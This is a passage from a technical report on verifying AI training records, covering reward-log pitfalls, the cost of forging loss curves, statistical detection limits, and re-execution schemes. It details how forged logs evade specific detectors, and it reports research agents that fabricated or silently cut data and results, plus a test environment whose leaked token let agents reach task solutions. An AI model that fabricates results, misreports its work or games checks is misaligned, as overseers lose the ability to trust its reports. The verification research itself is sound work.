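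When training suddenly goes wrong, several logged metrics often change at once. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, entropy collapsed in a run without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the gradient norm reached 47,000 at step 90, four orders of magnitude higher than in the runs with the penalty.

### Filters, scoring rules and loopholes

Unanimous groups provide no learning signal, so many developers discard them and draw more tasks until the batch is full. If the log averages only the remaining groups, the logged reward is closer to 0.5 than the true pass rate. With the beta distribution used above and groups of eight, a true rise in the pass rate from 0.4 to 0.6 would appear as a rise from about 0.47 to 0.53, and the scatter would fall by about 30%.

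Filtering also changes the mix of tasks. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) explains that a domain's share of the remaining groups is proportional to its share of the input times the fraction of its groups with mixed results. This share of the remaining groups can rise and then fall as the model improves, even if the input stays the same. The surviving logs do not identify the discarded groups, so the paper's own training mix cannot be reconstructed, and an auditor could easily face the same problem.

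How unfinished attempts are scored can matter even more. In the K2 search run, the share of attempts cut off at the length limit rose from 14.3% to 22.4%. The average reward rose from 55.4% to 61.8% excluding these attempts, but only from 47.6% to 47.9% counting them as zero. The same run can therefore produce a rising curve or a nearly flat one, so an auditor has to know which convention the developer used.

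Changing the scoring rule in the middle of a run can make the reward jump even if the model hasn't changed. The K2 instruction-following expert received 0.25 for declining to answer an answerable question. If a model declined 20% of such questions and the developer cut this credit to zero, the average reward on them would immediately drop by 0.05. A log that records each part of the reward separately would show the cause.

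Reward can also jump when a model finds a loophole. The K2 team's test environments included a GitHub access token that initially, by mistake, gave agents access to the team's private repositories, where they could find solutions to the tasks. An agent that learned to look there would score much higher without becoming more capable, and its reward would drop again once the team removed the access. Such a jump would probably take several steps, because each update makes the behavior only somewhat more common, whereas a splice or a new scoring rule takes effect in one step.

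### Differences between seeds

Repeated runs of the same recipe often end with similar scores. Across three seeds, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations of at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. In *SD-Search* (2026), five seeds gave an average score of 0.428 with a standard deviation of 0.008. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), scores from two seeds differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark except one, where the gap was 4.0.

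Training runs that differ only in their seeds can vary much more in behaviour than in score. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) describes three such runs, in which a model was trained to fill in a checklist of 12 possible findings from an X-ray. The untrained model listed 10.4 findings on average, and the three trained copies listed 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9. An auditor who had seen only the third run might have thought that training made answers longer and flagged the first as suspicious.

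### Comparison with pre-training loss

Most of these tests are weaker than their counterparts for pre-training loss. The standard deviation between seeds was about 2% of the score in *SD-Search*, compared with about 0.02% of the final loss for Luo and colleagues' small language models. Some of the difference comes from noise in the benchmarks, but an auditor must still accept a much wider range of reward curves. The error margin on Khatri and colleagues' ceiling is about 3% of its value, whereas the multi-power law predicted whole loss curves with an average error of around 0.2%.

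Reward logs are also short. The K2 search run had 40 steps, compared with 210,000 in the first phase of the flagship's pre-training. With 40 values, the auditor can measure the scatter only to within about 14%, and the correlation between neighbouring residuals has a standard error of 0.16. Forty values are too few to test for correlations that fade slowly or for unusual tails.

The most promising test is probably a version of the shared-batch test for loss. If the developer declares which tasks it used in each step, the auditor can measure their difficulty with a reference model and predict which steps should have had high or low rewards. With 64 tasks, 8 attempts each and a $\tau$ of 0.35, the choice of tasks causes about 90% of the variance in the logged reward. If the reference model's pass rates had a correlation of 0.7 with the trained model's, the predicted and logged fluctuations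 should have a correlation of about 0.66, which would be detectable even in 40 steps.

Some developers already have the necessary measurements. Before training the K2 reasoning expert, its developers had the starting model attempt each candidate task eight times and removed the tasks it solved seven or eight times. These pass rates would become less accurate as the model learned, so the auditor might have to measure them again with a later checkpoint. The test would also lose power if the log were missing the groups whose attempts all passed or all failed, since those come mostly from the easiest and hardest tasks.

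## What a realistic forgery costs

A forger who knows how a test works can usually pass it with some extra effort. The effort is small for a loss column alone, but it grows with each additional item that has to agree with that column, such as gradient norms, timestamps, declared settings, data order and checkpoints.

### A formula with added noise

The easiest forgery is a smooth curve with random numbers added. It takes minutes and no training hardware, and the forger needs only a rough idea of where the loss should start and end. It would pass a final-digit test, but it lacks slow fluctuations, occasional spikes and noise consistent with the batch size.

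AI research agents have already produced results this way. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, describes an AI-written conference submission that reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%. Its evaluation script added normally distributed noise to a fixed success rate of 0.85. The reported figure looks normal, and the fabrication was detectable only from the code.

A better-informed forger could replace the simple formula with a published law such as the multi-power law, which gives the loss at every step of a declared schedule. Its constants for three small models are public. The extra requirement is mostly knowledge. For a frontier model, the forger would have to guess the constants, as would an auditor who had no genuine runs from the same developer.

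### Programs that generate curves

Researchers have built programs that predict training curves so that developers can stop unpromising runs early. Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained one called LC-PFN entirely on artificial curves. Each of these is a weighted sum of three simple functions plus noise:

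$$y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k f_k(t) + \varepsilon_t$$

The functions $f_k$ are a power law, a stretched exponential and an inverse logarithm. The noise $\varepsilon_t$ is normally distributed and independent from step to step, with the same variance throughout the curve. The software draws all the constants at random, then keeps only curves that stay between 0 and 1 and end higher than they started.

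LC-PFN was trained without any real curves. Researchers then gave it the beginnings of 20,000 real curves from image, text, protein and tabular tasks, and its predictions of the rest were competitive with those of an established statistical method that can take more than 10,000 times as long.

So the overall shape of many real curves is simple enough for three formulas to imitate. The experiment measured how well LC-PFN predicted real curves, not whether anyone could tell artificial curves from real ones, so it doesn't show that the artificial curves look realistic in detail. LC-PFN also handles at most 100 points and subsamples anything longer, which removes most of the step-to-step detail in a long log. The artificial noise is independent from one point to the next, has no spikes and isn't connected to a batch size, so these curves would fail the same noise tests as curves made from a hand-picked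 formula.

LC-PFN still does well on the smooth part of language-model curves. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used various forecasters to predict the loss or reward at eight later points from the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs. Their skill score is 0 for repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On pre-training losses, LC-PFN scored 0.66 and the best language model, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.70. On reward curves from reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method scored only 0.13.

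Reward curves are probably easier to forge because they are hard to predict. A forged curve only has to fall within the range that the auditor would accept, and that range is wide when nobody can predict rewards well. The forger doesn't have to predict what the declared run would really have done.

These forecasters need the beginning of a real run, but a predictor called NCPL needs only the declared settings, including the model's size and shape, the number of tokens, the batch size, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) built it in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* by fine-tuning a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on the logs of 3,225 public pre-training runs, all of models with at most 430 million parameters. A version that predicts the whole loss curve had a mean error of 0.025 to 0.028 on new runs in that size range, and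 0.036 to 0.042 on larger models of up to 1.2 billion parameters.

These errors are several times larger than those of the multi-power law, but a forger can use NCPL without any runs, while the multi-power law requires three real runs of the same model before it can predict anything.

NCPL's range is narrow, however. Its training logs included no sparse models and only two choices of training data. When Zhao and colleagues retrained it on their own collection of runs, its skill was 0.79 when the training set included other runs from the same experiment and 0.28 when it did not. NCPL seems to work largely by interpolating between similar runs, and few runs similar to a frontier run are public.

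NCPL also learns to predict an average, so its curves should be smooth, and the forger would still have to add noise. Nobody seems to have published a generator of full step-by-step logs with realistic noise and several mutually consistent columns. None of these papers tests whether a generated curve could pass for a real one.

### Public logs as templates

Many real logs are public, and a forger can use one as a template because it already has the digit patterns, autocorrelation, spikes and links between columns that a formula lacks. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2019) released 71,638,836 loss measurements from 168,160 models with *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*. These logs would make poor templates for a modern language model, because they average only about 426 measurements per model and the models were trained with older optimizers than the Adam variants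 used in most large runs today.

Newer logs are closer to what a forger would want. Zhao and colleagues found 19,650 runs in the public experiment trackers of open training projects, 14,370 Hugging Face model repositories with a training history file, and 1,516 logs from a training speed contest. Many of the Hugging Face logs are sparse. A typical one has about 350 points, or 7 for every 2% of the run, while logs from organised projects have roughly 3,000 points in total. The release of *K2-Horizon* adds logs at frontier scale, including the spikes on abandoned branches.

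Copying a public run's log takes almost no effort, but the copy fits only that run's model size, batch size, schedule and data. If the forger declares those same settings, anyone who knows the original run may recognise the copy. Otherwise, the forger must change the numbers to fit the declared settings, and every change risks making the log's columns inconsistent with each other.

The auditor also has the public logs, and comparing the residuals of a submitted curve with those of 20,000 public ones takes little compute. With 3,000 steps per log, the largest chance correlation should be below 0.1, so a copy would stand out even with fresh noise mixed in. A forger can avoid this search by using their own unpublished runs as a template, but they must have paid for those runs.

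Nguyen and colleagues tested a forgery in which the forger completed only part of a training run and filled in the rest of the record by repeating the last genuine epoch (one full pass through the data) with slight noise. The forger faked 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps, and so still had to do at least half of the training.

None of the statistical detectors that missed these records used a simple correlation between epochs. The added noise was only a tenth as large as the usual step-to-step change, so a repeated stretch would have a correlation of about 0.99 with the original. That should be obvious if the batch order normally changes between epochs. Repeating a stretch would also be harder in a typical language-model run, which makes few or no repeat passes through its data.

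### A small run presented as a large one

The most convincing log comes from real training, and a small run takes very little compute compared with a large one. The table uses $6ND$ to estimate the number of operations for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, with an assumed rate of $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second for one GPU. The predicted losses come from the 2024 re-fit of the Chinchilla formula.

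| | Small run | Small run, same tokens per parameter as declared | Declared run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 1 billion | 1 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 20 billion | 214 billion | 15 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 214 | 214 |
| Operations | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| GPU-hours | 83 | 890 | 4.4 million |
| Predicted final loss | 2.53 | 2.32 | 1.93 |

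The declared run takes about 50,000 times as much computation as the smallest one. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the smallest run costs about $250 and the declared run about $13 million. The smallest run is also about 80 times below the reporting threshold of $10^{22}$ operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so its owner would not have to declare it.

The small log has a genuine number format, slow fluctuations and consistent columns, and it shows the right response to the learning rate if the schedule had the declared shape. An auditor would learn little from its spikes, because spike counts in the K2-Horizon models did not follow model size. Bergsma and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues found that suitably normalized curves from models of different sizes nearly coincide, so the log's overall shape can also be right. This requires matching the number of tokens per parameter,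 which raises the computation about elevenfold, to 890 GPU-hours, still only 1/4,900 of the declared amount.

The level of the loss doesn't carry over, and the smallest run should end about 0.6 nats too high. The auditor can't settle this with a universal scaling law, but could measure the loss of a public model of similar size on a sample of the declared data, and should easily see a gap of 0.6 nats.

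The log will also have either the wrong number of steps or the wrong amount of noise. Suppose the declared batch size is 16 million tokens. The declared run would then last 937,500 steps, but 20 billion tokens are enough for only 1,250. Stretching them over 937,500 steps would require batches 750 times smaller, which would make the sampling noise $\sqrt{750} \approx 27$ times too large. Even with 214 billion tokens, the noise would be about eight times too large. The forger could rescale the numbers, but the log would then no longer be a genuine record, and the other columns would need matching changes.

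For the same reason, the small run can't have used most of the declared data. If its tiny batches were random samples of the declared ones, its residuals would correlate at most about 0.04 with those of a reference model on the full batches. For a genuine log, the correlation might reach 0.7.

Evidence from outside the log could also expose the swap. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes comparing a claimed run with records of GPU activity and memory use, which would catch someone who had used 83 GPU-hours and declared 4.4 million. This comparison would be less effective against a developer who had used 4.4 million GPU-hours on a forbidden model, because the chips would have been busy for the right length of time and only finer details of their activity might differ. According to the paper, someone with deep control of the machine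 could also falsify the activity records.

### AI agents that invent results

People no longer have to do all this work themselves. In fact, AI research agents sometimes invent results without anyone asking them to.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran two research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, 20 times each on an invented classification task. They secretly mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so an honest method should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. In two runs, Agent Laboratory used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and did not disclose this in its paper. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or invented data in five runs and did not always disclose it.

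In four of these seven runs, the reported accuracy was between 97% and 100%. Anyone who knew about the mislabelled examples could have seen from the number alone that something was wrong. The other three scores were 66.0%, 71.0% and 80.3%, which are at or near what an honest run could achieve.

It is unclear how much of this counts as dishonesty. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Shah told a research-integrity conference that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. The preprint more cautiously suggests that the agents' internal feedback favours quick solutions, and Agent Laboratory's logs record faster training or prototyping as the reason.

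Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent compare 6,978 results in 144 AI-written papers with the papers' code and logs. It classed 21.2% of the results as fabricated, a label that covered any mismatch between paper and code, including bugs and wrongly implemented formulas. Human experts checked 144 of its findings in a sample of 30 papers and confirmed 142. For about 7.5% of all results, the code simulated or hardcoded part of the experiment. Fabrication rates ranged from over 50% of results for some systems to 0.4% for the newest one, so fabrication may become rarer as agents improve.

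Other research describes behaviour that resembles particular kinds of forgery. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites log analyses in which, after a failed run, agents generated placeholder data and reported results as if the run had succeeded. In *Beyond Execution* (2026), Yu, Xu and colleagues found that agents often reduced the dataset or training budget without saying so, which amounts to presenting a small run as a larger one.

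Misused real numbers may be more common than invented ones. *Beyond fabrication* examined 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run.

None of these studies asked an agent to forge a training log, so they measure how often agents cut corners more than how well agents could deceive an auditor. Tests of what language models know about training are better evidence of that skill. When Zhao and colleagues showed models two completed curves and two sets of settings, the strongest models matched curves to settings correctly 82% to 86% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted from a description that one code change would raise the loss by 0.098 nats, and the measured increase was 0.116.

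A forger who knew little about training could get much of the necessary knowledge from a commercial model, and an agent could probably do the tedious work of keeping many columns consistent. Auditors can use the same models, but they gain less if the forged curve already fits all the information those models can provide.

### Which tests each forgery would pass

In the table, "pass" means that the test would probably miss the forgery. The costs are rough estimates for forging the curve and its log, and exclude forging checkpoints. Asterisks mark entries with some experimental support, and the others rest on reasoning alone. The evidence on final digits comes from invented response times in psychology, and that on partly faked runs comes from networks with at most about 500,000 parameters.

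| Forgery | Cost | Final digits | Noise and spikes | Declared schedule and size | Search for copied noise | Reference model on declared batches | Re-execution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple formula with noise | Minutes | Pass* | Fail | Usually fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Published law or neural predictor, with noise | Hours | Pass* | Usually fail | Often pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
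| Public log as template | Hours | Pass | Pass if the batch size matches | Pass if the settings match | Fail | Fail unless the data order matches | Fail |
| Partly faked run that repeats its own record | 50% to 90% of an honest run | Pass | Pass* | Unclear | Fail | Fail in the faked part | Usually fail* |
| Small run presented as a large one | 83 to 890 GPU-hours | Pass | Fail on scatter or step count | Pass on shape, fail on level | Pass if the run is unpublished | Fail | Fail |

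## How well statistical detection works

The difference between the probability distributions of forged and honest curves sets an exact limit on how well any test can tell them apart. If forgers produced every possible curve with the same probability as honest developers, an auditor could only guess. Experiments so far have mostly measured how particular detectors did against particular forgeries, not this general limit.

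### A limit on every test

Let $P$ be the probability distribution of honest curves and $Q$ that of forged ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same set of curves:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A\,\lvert Q(A) - P(A)\rvert.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no curve could come from both. Any test divides curves into those it flags and those it accepts. If $F$ is the flagged set, the detection rate is $Q(F)$ and the false-positive rate is $P(F)$, so

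$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-positive rate} = Q(F) - P(F) \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

At a distance of 0.1, a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest runs can detect at most 15% of forgeries. The best test flags every curve more probable under $Q$ than under $P$ and reaches the limit.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived the corresponding limit on the AUC. They were studying AI-generated text, but their theorem holds for any two distributions. The AUC is the detection rate averaged over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, and the detection rate cannot exceed 1 or the false-positive rate $x$ plus the distance $\delta$. Therefore

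$$\mathrm{AUC} \le \int_0^1 \min(x+\delta,\,1)\,dx = \frac12 + \delta - \frac{\delta^2}{2},$$

which is 0.595 for $\delta = 0.1$.

A small distance between the real and forged distributions can grow as the auditor gets more data. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, point out that for $n$ independent samples the distance is roughly $1 - e^{-cn}$, where $c$ depends on how much the two distributions differ. Suppose a forger's only mistake is making the noise 5% too large. If the noise is normal, the distance for a single logged value is only about 0.024. But with 10,000 independent steps, an auditor can measure the size of the noise to within about 0.7%, so the 5% error is easy to see.

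That only works if the auditor knows how large the noise should be. Suppose the noise level varies by about 20% between honest runs because of differences in data and logging code. Forged runs vary just as much but are 5% noisier on average. Even if the auditor could measure one run's noise level exactly from an endless log, the AUC could not exceed 0.595, because the distance between the two distributions of noise levels is only about 0.1. More runs from the same developer would help, as would knowing the settings that explain the differences between honest runs.

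Extra information never reduces the distance, because the auditor can ignore it. For some forgeries, the distance is zero when the auditor has only the curve. For example, a developer who trained a forbidden model can submit the log of a permitted run with that run's true settings, and the curve will be genuine.

Nobody knows the distance between real training curves and realistic forgeries. Sadasivan and colleagues call this distance extremely challenging to estimate even for text, where samples are plentiful. Testing a particular detector gives only a lower bound on how well the best detector could perform.

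### The SciCheck experiment

Nguyen and colleagues ran what seems to be the most direct experiment on fabricated training records. They used three kinds of small network: a multilayer perceptron that classified simulated particle collisions, a convolutional network that told cats from dogs, and an autoencoder that compressed and reconstructed handwritten digits. They trained each kind at about 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 parameters for 25 epochs.

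At every step, the trainer recorded 15 or 16 statistics, mostly about the gradient. The verifier recorded the same statistics while training a reference model, and three detectors learned from that record what honest training looks like. The detectors were the Anomaly Transformer, a neural network that compares each step with its neighbours, and two standard methods for finding outliers, the Isolation Forest and the One-Class SVM.

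The experiment included 405 honest runs and 405 of the partly faked runs described earlier, with 10%, 30% or 50% of the record copied. None of the three detectors had an AUC above 0.56 on the partly faked runs for any kind of network. The same detectors could find some other kinds of cheating. For example, when the trainer secretly corrupted part of the training labels, the Anomaly Transformer had an AUC of 0.98 for the perceptron and 1.00 for the autoencoder.

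A statistic can work very well against a form of tampering whose effect is known in advance. One of the recorded quantities is the effective signal,

$$\eta = \frac{\bar g^2}{\bar g^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where $\bar g$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gradient's entries. If a saboteur flips the sign of a random share $s$ of the entries, the mean shrinks by a factor of $1-2s$ and the denominator stays the same, so $\eta$ falls by a factor of about $(1-2s)^2$. Flipping 30% of the entries should leave 16% of the signal. With a cutoff at 40% of the verifier's own signal, this check caught every run with 30% or 50% flipped. It caught no perceptrons or autoencoders with 10% flipped, which should still have 64% of their signal.

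False positives exceeded the rate set in calibration. Nguyen and colleagues chose thresholds that rejected fewer than 5% of honest runs, then applied them with a verifier whose reference run was not used in the calibration. The average rejection rates of honest runs rose to 5.2%, 6.7% and 9.6% for the three kinds of network. Most of the excess came from one verifier per kind, whose single reference run was atypical. An auditor of a frontier model would probably have at most one comparable reference run.

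### Why the detectors missed a repeated epoch

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that statistics of this kind cannot detect fabricated runs. They say the noise added to the copied records was as large as the natural variation between steps, but according to their setup it was only a tenth as large, so the fabricated runs were close copies.

SciCheck's copy check counts a step as a repeat if its distance from the step one epoch earlier is at most 0.02 times the run's median distance between neighbouring steps. The added noise should have put the copies at about 0.1 times that median, five times the limit, and the check never flagged a repeat.

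A tolerance of 0.2 or 0.3 would probably have caught most of these forgeries. In a genuine run, 15 or 16 statistics should rarely all come that close to their values one epoch earlier, because the batches are different. The check rejects a run when more than 5% of its steps are repeats, and even the mildest forgery had 10% of its steps copied. Simply correlating the statistics with those from the previous epoch should work too. Both remedies are inferred from the published settings, and nobody seems to have tested them on the records.

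The three detectors were poorly suited to finding repeats. The Anomaly Transformer processed 30 steps at a time, but each copied step's original was 166 to 1,328 steps earlier, depending on the network. The other two detectors apparently scored each step by itself. A copy of an honest step looks honest when scored alone, so an AUC of 0.56 is weak evidence about the total variation distance. That distance was probably close to 1 for this forgery, because honest runs almost never repeat themselves.

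Adding more noise to the copies would not be enough to escape detection, because the record would become too noisy and still correlate with the original. But the remedies would not help against a forger who drew fresh noise instead of copying. The forger would have to reproduce the relations between all the statistics, but could estimate them from the genuine part of the run. No one knows how well any detector would do against that. A forger could also copy statistics from a separate honest run, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge would pass their statistical checks.

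Chang, Jiang and colleagues also defeated a scheme that authenticated training records by their statistics alone (*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, 2025).

### Fabricated result tables

Detectors have done better on tables of results that a language model invented. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, collected 1,012 recent papers by human researchers on language processing and had GPT-4o write 976 fake ones on similar topics. Their main clue is that the invented tables paired conventional headings with unusual numbers. They used a language model to measure how predictable the headings and labels were and, separately, how predictable the digits were.

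The numbers also had simpler faults, such as repeating values more often, rising or falling too steadily down a column, and having fewer decimal places. A classifier that combined all these features, using the old model GPT-2 to measure predictability, had an AUC of 0.987. Three doctoral students who looked at 50 of the tables scored 0.66.

The AUC fell only to 0.883 on fake papers written by GPT-5.2, which the classifier had not seen in training, but with the threshold set for about 5% false positives, the detection rate fell from 93.3% to 21.8%. AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no auditor would use because they flag too many honest researchers. Huang and colleagues recommend their method only for deciding which papers to examine by hand.

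Some of the success may come from recognising AI writing rather than false numbers. In the experiment, all the AI-written papers had invented results and all the human ones presumably had real results, so there were no AI-written tables of genuine measurements. The features would not apply directly to training curves. A curve has no headings, and a forger would normally generate it with a program rather than ask a language model to write out each digit.

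The fake papers were also not written to evade this detector, whereas a forger of training logs might well try to avoid detection. Evasion can be very effective with text. When Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly paraphrased passages that carried a hidden statistical watermark, the detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 99.3% to 9.7%.

### How often a flag is right

When 10 of 1,000 submitted runs are forged, as in the earlier example, a test with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate flags about 8 forged runs and 50 honest ones, so about 14% of its flags are correct. A test that did only as well on curves as the table classifier did on GPT-5.2's papers would flag about 2 forged runs and 53 honest ones, so about 4% of its flags would be correct.

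At 80% detection, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.8% for half of the flags to be right, and about 0.04% for 95% of them to be right. If a test flags none of $n$ independent honest runs, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the false-positive rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.8% therefore takes roughly 370 honest runs with no flags, and showing that it is below 0.04% takes roughly 7,000. Even if the 58 training logs in the K2-Horizon release were independent, they could at best show that the rate is below about 5%.

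Requiring two tests to agree helps if their errors are unrelated. Two such tests would both flag about 6.4 of the forgeries and 2.5 of the honest runs, so 72% of the joint flags would be right. In practice, the errors often have a common cause. For example, an unusual data mixture could make an honest run fail both a test of the noise and a test of the curve's shape.

It would be better to use the flags to choose which developers undergo a more resource-intensive check. Only 58 of the 1,000 developers would then need it, although it would miss the 2 forgeries that the first test didn't flag.

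### What re-execution adds

Re-execution tests whether the recorded computation leads to the recorded result, so a forger needs more than plausible numbers. SciCheck's version adapts a 2021 scheme called proof-of-learning.

The trainer divides the run into segments of 50 steps. For each segment, the trainer records the starting checkpoint, the batches and the final weights. At the end of every epoch, the trainer publishes a hash of these records, which is a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered them. The verifier then picks segments at random, trains from the starting weights $w_{\text{start}}$ on the recorded batches, and compares the resulting weights $\hat w$ with the recorded ones:

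$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat w - w_{\text{end}}\rVert}{\lVert \hat w - w_{\text{start}}\rVert}.$$

The error $e$ is close to 0 for an honest segment, with small differences due to rounding. It is 1 if the forger skipped the segment and recorded the same checkpoint at both ends.

If a share $s$ of the segments is fabricated and the verifier checks $k$ of them, the forgery passes only if every draw lands on a genuine segment. The chance of catching it is therefore at least

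$$1 - (1-s)^k.$$

To catch a run with 10% fabricated at least 95% of the time, the verifier needs $0.9^k \le 0.05$, so 29 segments are enough.

| Share of the run fabricated | Segments needed for 95% detection |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of segments to check does not depend on the length of the run. With 10 segments, the formula predicts that at most 35%, 3% and 0.1% of forgeries would pass at the three levels of fabrication tested. Nguyen and colleagues measured 31% to 49%, 2% to 4%, and none. The 49%, for the convolutional network, was mostly due to chance in which segments were drawn. In one case, though, the segment in which training had stopped was drawn and still passed, because 35 of its 50 steps were genuine and brought the error just below the tolerance.

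The trainer must commit to the whole run before the verifier chooses which segments to check. A trainer who knew the choice in advance could train honestly for those segments and invent the rest. Choosing segments after each epoch would save storage, because the trainer could delete the other checkpoints. But if the number of checks were fixed, a trainer who had seen the last one could fake the rest of the run without being checked. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that earlier draws don't help the trainer predict later ones.

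An auditor cannot add these commitments afterwards. If a developer did not save checkpoints, or saved them without publishing hashes, the auditor can still re-run whatever exists, but the guarantee does not hold. The segments must also form one continuous chain that ends at the submitted model, but SciCheck does not yet enforce this requirement.

### The cost of re-running segments

SciCheck required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model. The reference run and the statistical detectors accounted for nearly all of it. Re-running 10 segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

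For a larger example, the OPEN-1B run saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Re-running 29 of those intervals would require 2,900 steps, or 3.6% of the run, and take about a day on the original 48 chips. The whole run took almost 28 days.

Storage can be the bigger problem. At four bytes per number, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model and Adam's two running averages take up about 840 gigabytes. A run of 937,500 steps with a checkpoint every 250 steps would produce about 3 petabytes. Developers could save fewer checkpoints, but each re-run would then be longer.

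*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off on four models, including the language model Qwen3-4B, with ten types of GPU. Different chips round differently, so a long honest re-run can drift from the recorded weights. The method compares gradients at the end of the segment and uses honest re-runs on various chips to set the allowed difference. Keeping evidence only every 2,000 steps cut storage 1,996-fold for Qwen3-4B, and the method still stopped every attack tested. Verification added 14.3% to the computation. These were mostly short fine-tuning jobs, so the figures may not apply to pre-training.

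Re-execution also produces false positives, and checking more segments makes one more likely. In the fixed configurations that Su and colleagues tested, up to 0.43% of honest steps exceeded the basic limit. If 29 checks each had that error rate and were independent, about 12% of honest runs would fail at least one. A limit three times as wide had an average error rate of 0.055% across changed configurations, which would reduce the share of honest runs that fail to 1.6%. These errors are easier to resolve than a suspicious curve, because the auditor can repeat the same segment on other hardware.

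Another option is to re-run updates during training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a fingerprint of the model at every update and immediately replays about 1% of updates, chosen at random. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, a trainer who tampers with 299 updates, only 0.4% of a run as long as OPEN-1B's, has a 95% chance of being caught. However, the practical version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with a sealed program on the trainer's own machine, which is a strong assumption if the trainer is a state.

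Even re-execution does not prove that a training record is honest. A bound on the share of fabricated segments does little to rule out a single altered one, which SciCheck would have sampled with a probability of only 1.5% to 12%. Nguyen and colleagues report that earlier research found ways to construct records that pass proof-of-learning with less computation than honest training, and that their own experiment did not include such attacks.

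### Using the curve to choose segments

Random draws are inefficient when a forger has altered only a small part of a run. Choi and colleagues proposed using cheap statistics to decide which segments to re-run. Their protocol puts a segment on the list if any of the following applies:

- the loss on held-out data rises or falls abruptly at that point
- the weights moved much more or less than in neighbouring segments
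- the model does not seem to remember the segment's declared data better than other data.

The verifier then adds some random segments to the list and re-runs every segment on it. Testing 1% of the data in each segment takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting the re-runs.

The method was tested on a 124-million-parameter language model trained in 18 segments of 1,000 steps each. In one experiment, the trainer secretly added 5% undeclared program code, or 50% more ordinary text, to one segment. The memory test did not detect the addition, because the model had also trained on all the declared data. But the weights had moved unusually far, and re-running the segment confirmed the problem. Liu and Sharma also found that these statistical checks on their own do not reliably detect added data.

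In another experiment, the loss curve was the weakest of the three clues. A forger skipped most of a training run by blending an early checkpoint with the final one, in proportions chosen to make the held-out loss fall smoothly. The memory test exposed the blended checkpoints because they had not learned the data the forger claimed to have trained them on.

The tests from the earlier sections could also help select segments to re-run. Candidates include a stretch that lacks the noise expected from its batches, a spike that appears only in the loss column, and a point where the correlation with a reference model disappears. A high false-positive rate does much less harm here, because a wrong flag leads only to one unnecessary re-run.

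Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, 5 of them fabricated, and the auditor can re-run only 29. Choosing at random gives a 14% chance of finding at least one fabricated segment. Now suppose a statistical test flags 80% of fabricated segments and 5% of honest ones, the same rates as in the earlier example where only 14% of accusations were correct. It would flag about 54 segments. Re-running 29 of those would raise the chance of finding a fabricated one to about 94%, assuming the test's errors are independent.

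A forger who knew the test could make the fabricated segments look especially normal, and an auditor who re-ran only suspicious segments would miss them all. The auditor should therefore reserve part of the budget for random draws, as Choi and colleagues do. Splitting the budget between 14 flagged segments and 15 random ones lowers the chance of catching the 5 fabricated segments from 94% to about 71%. But if a forger has invented 10% of a run and made the curve look perfect, the 15 random draws have a 79% chance of finding at least one fabricated segment.
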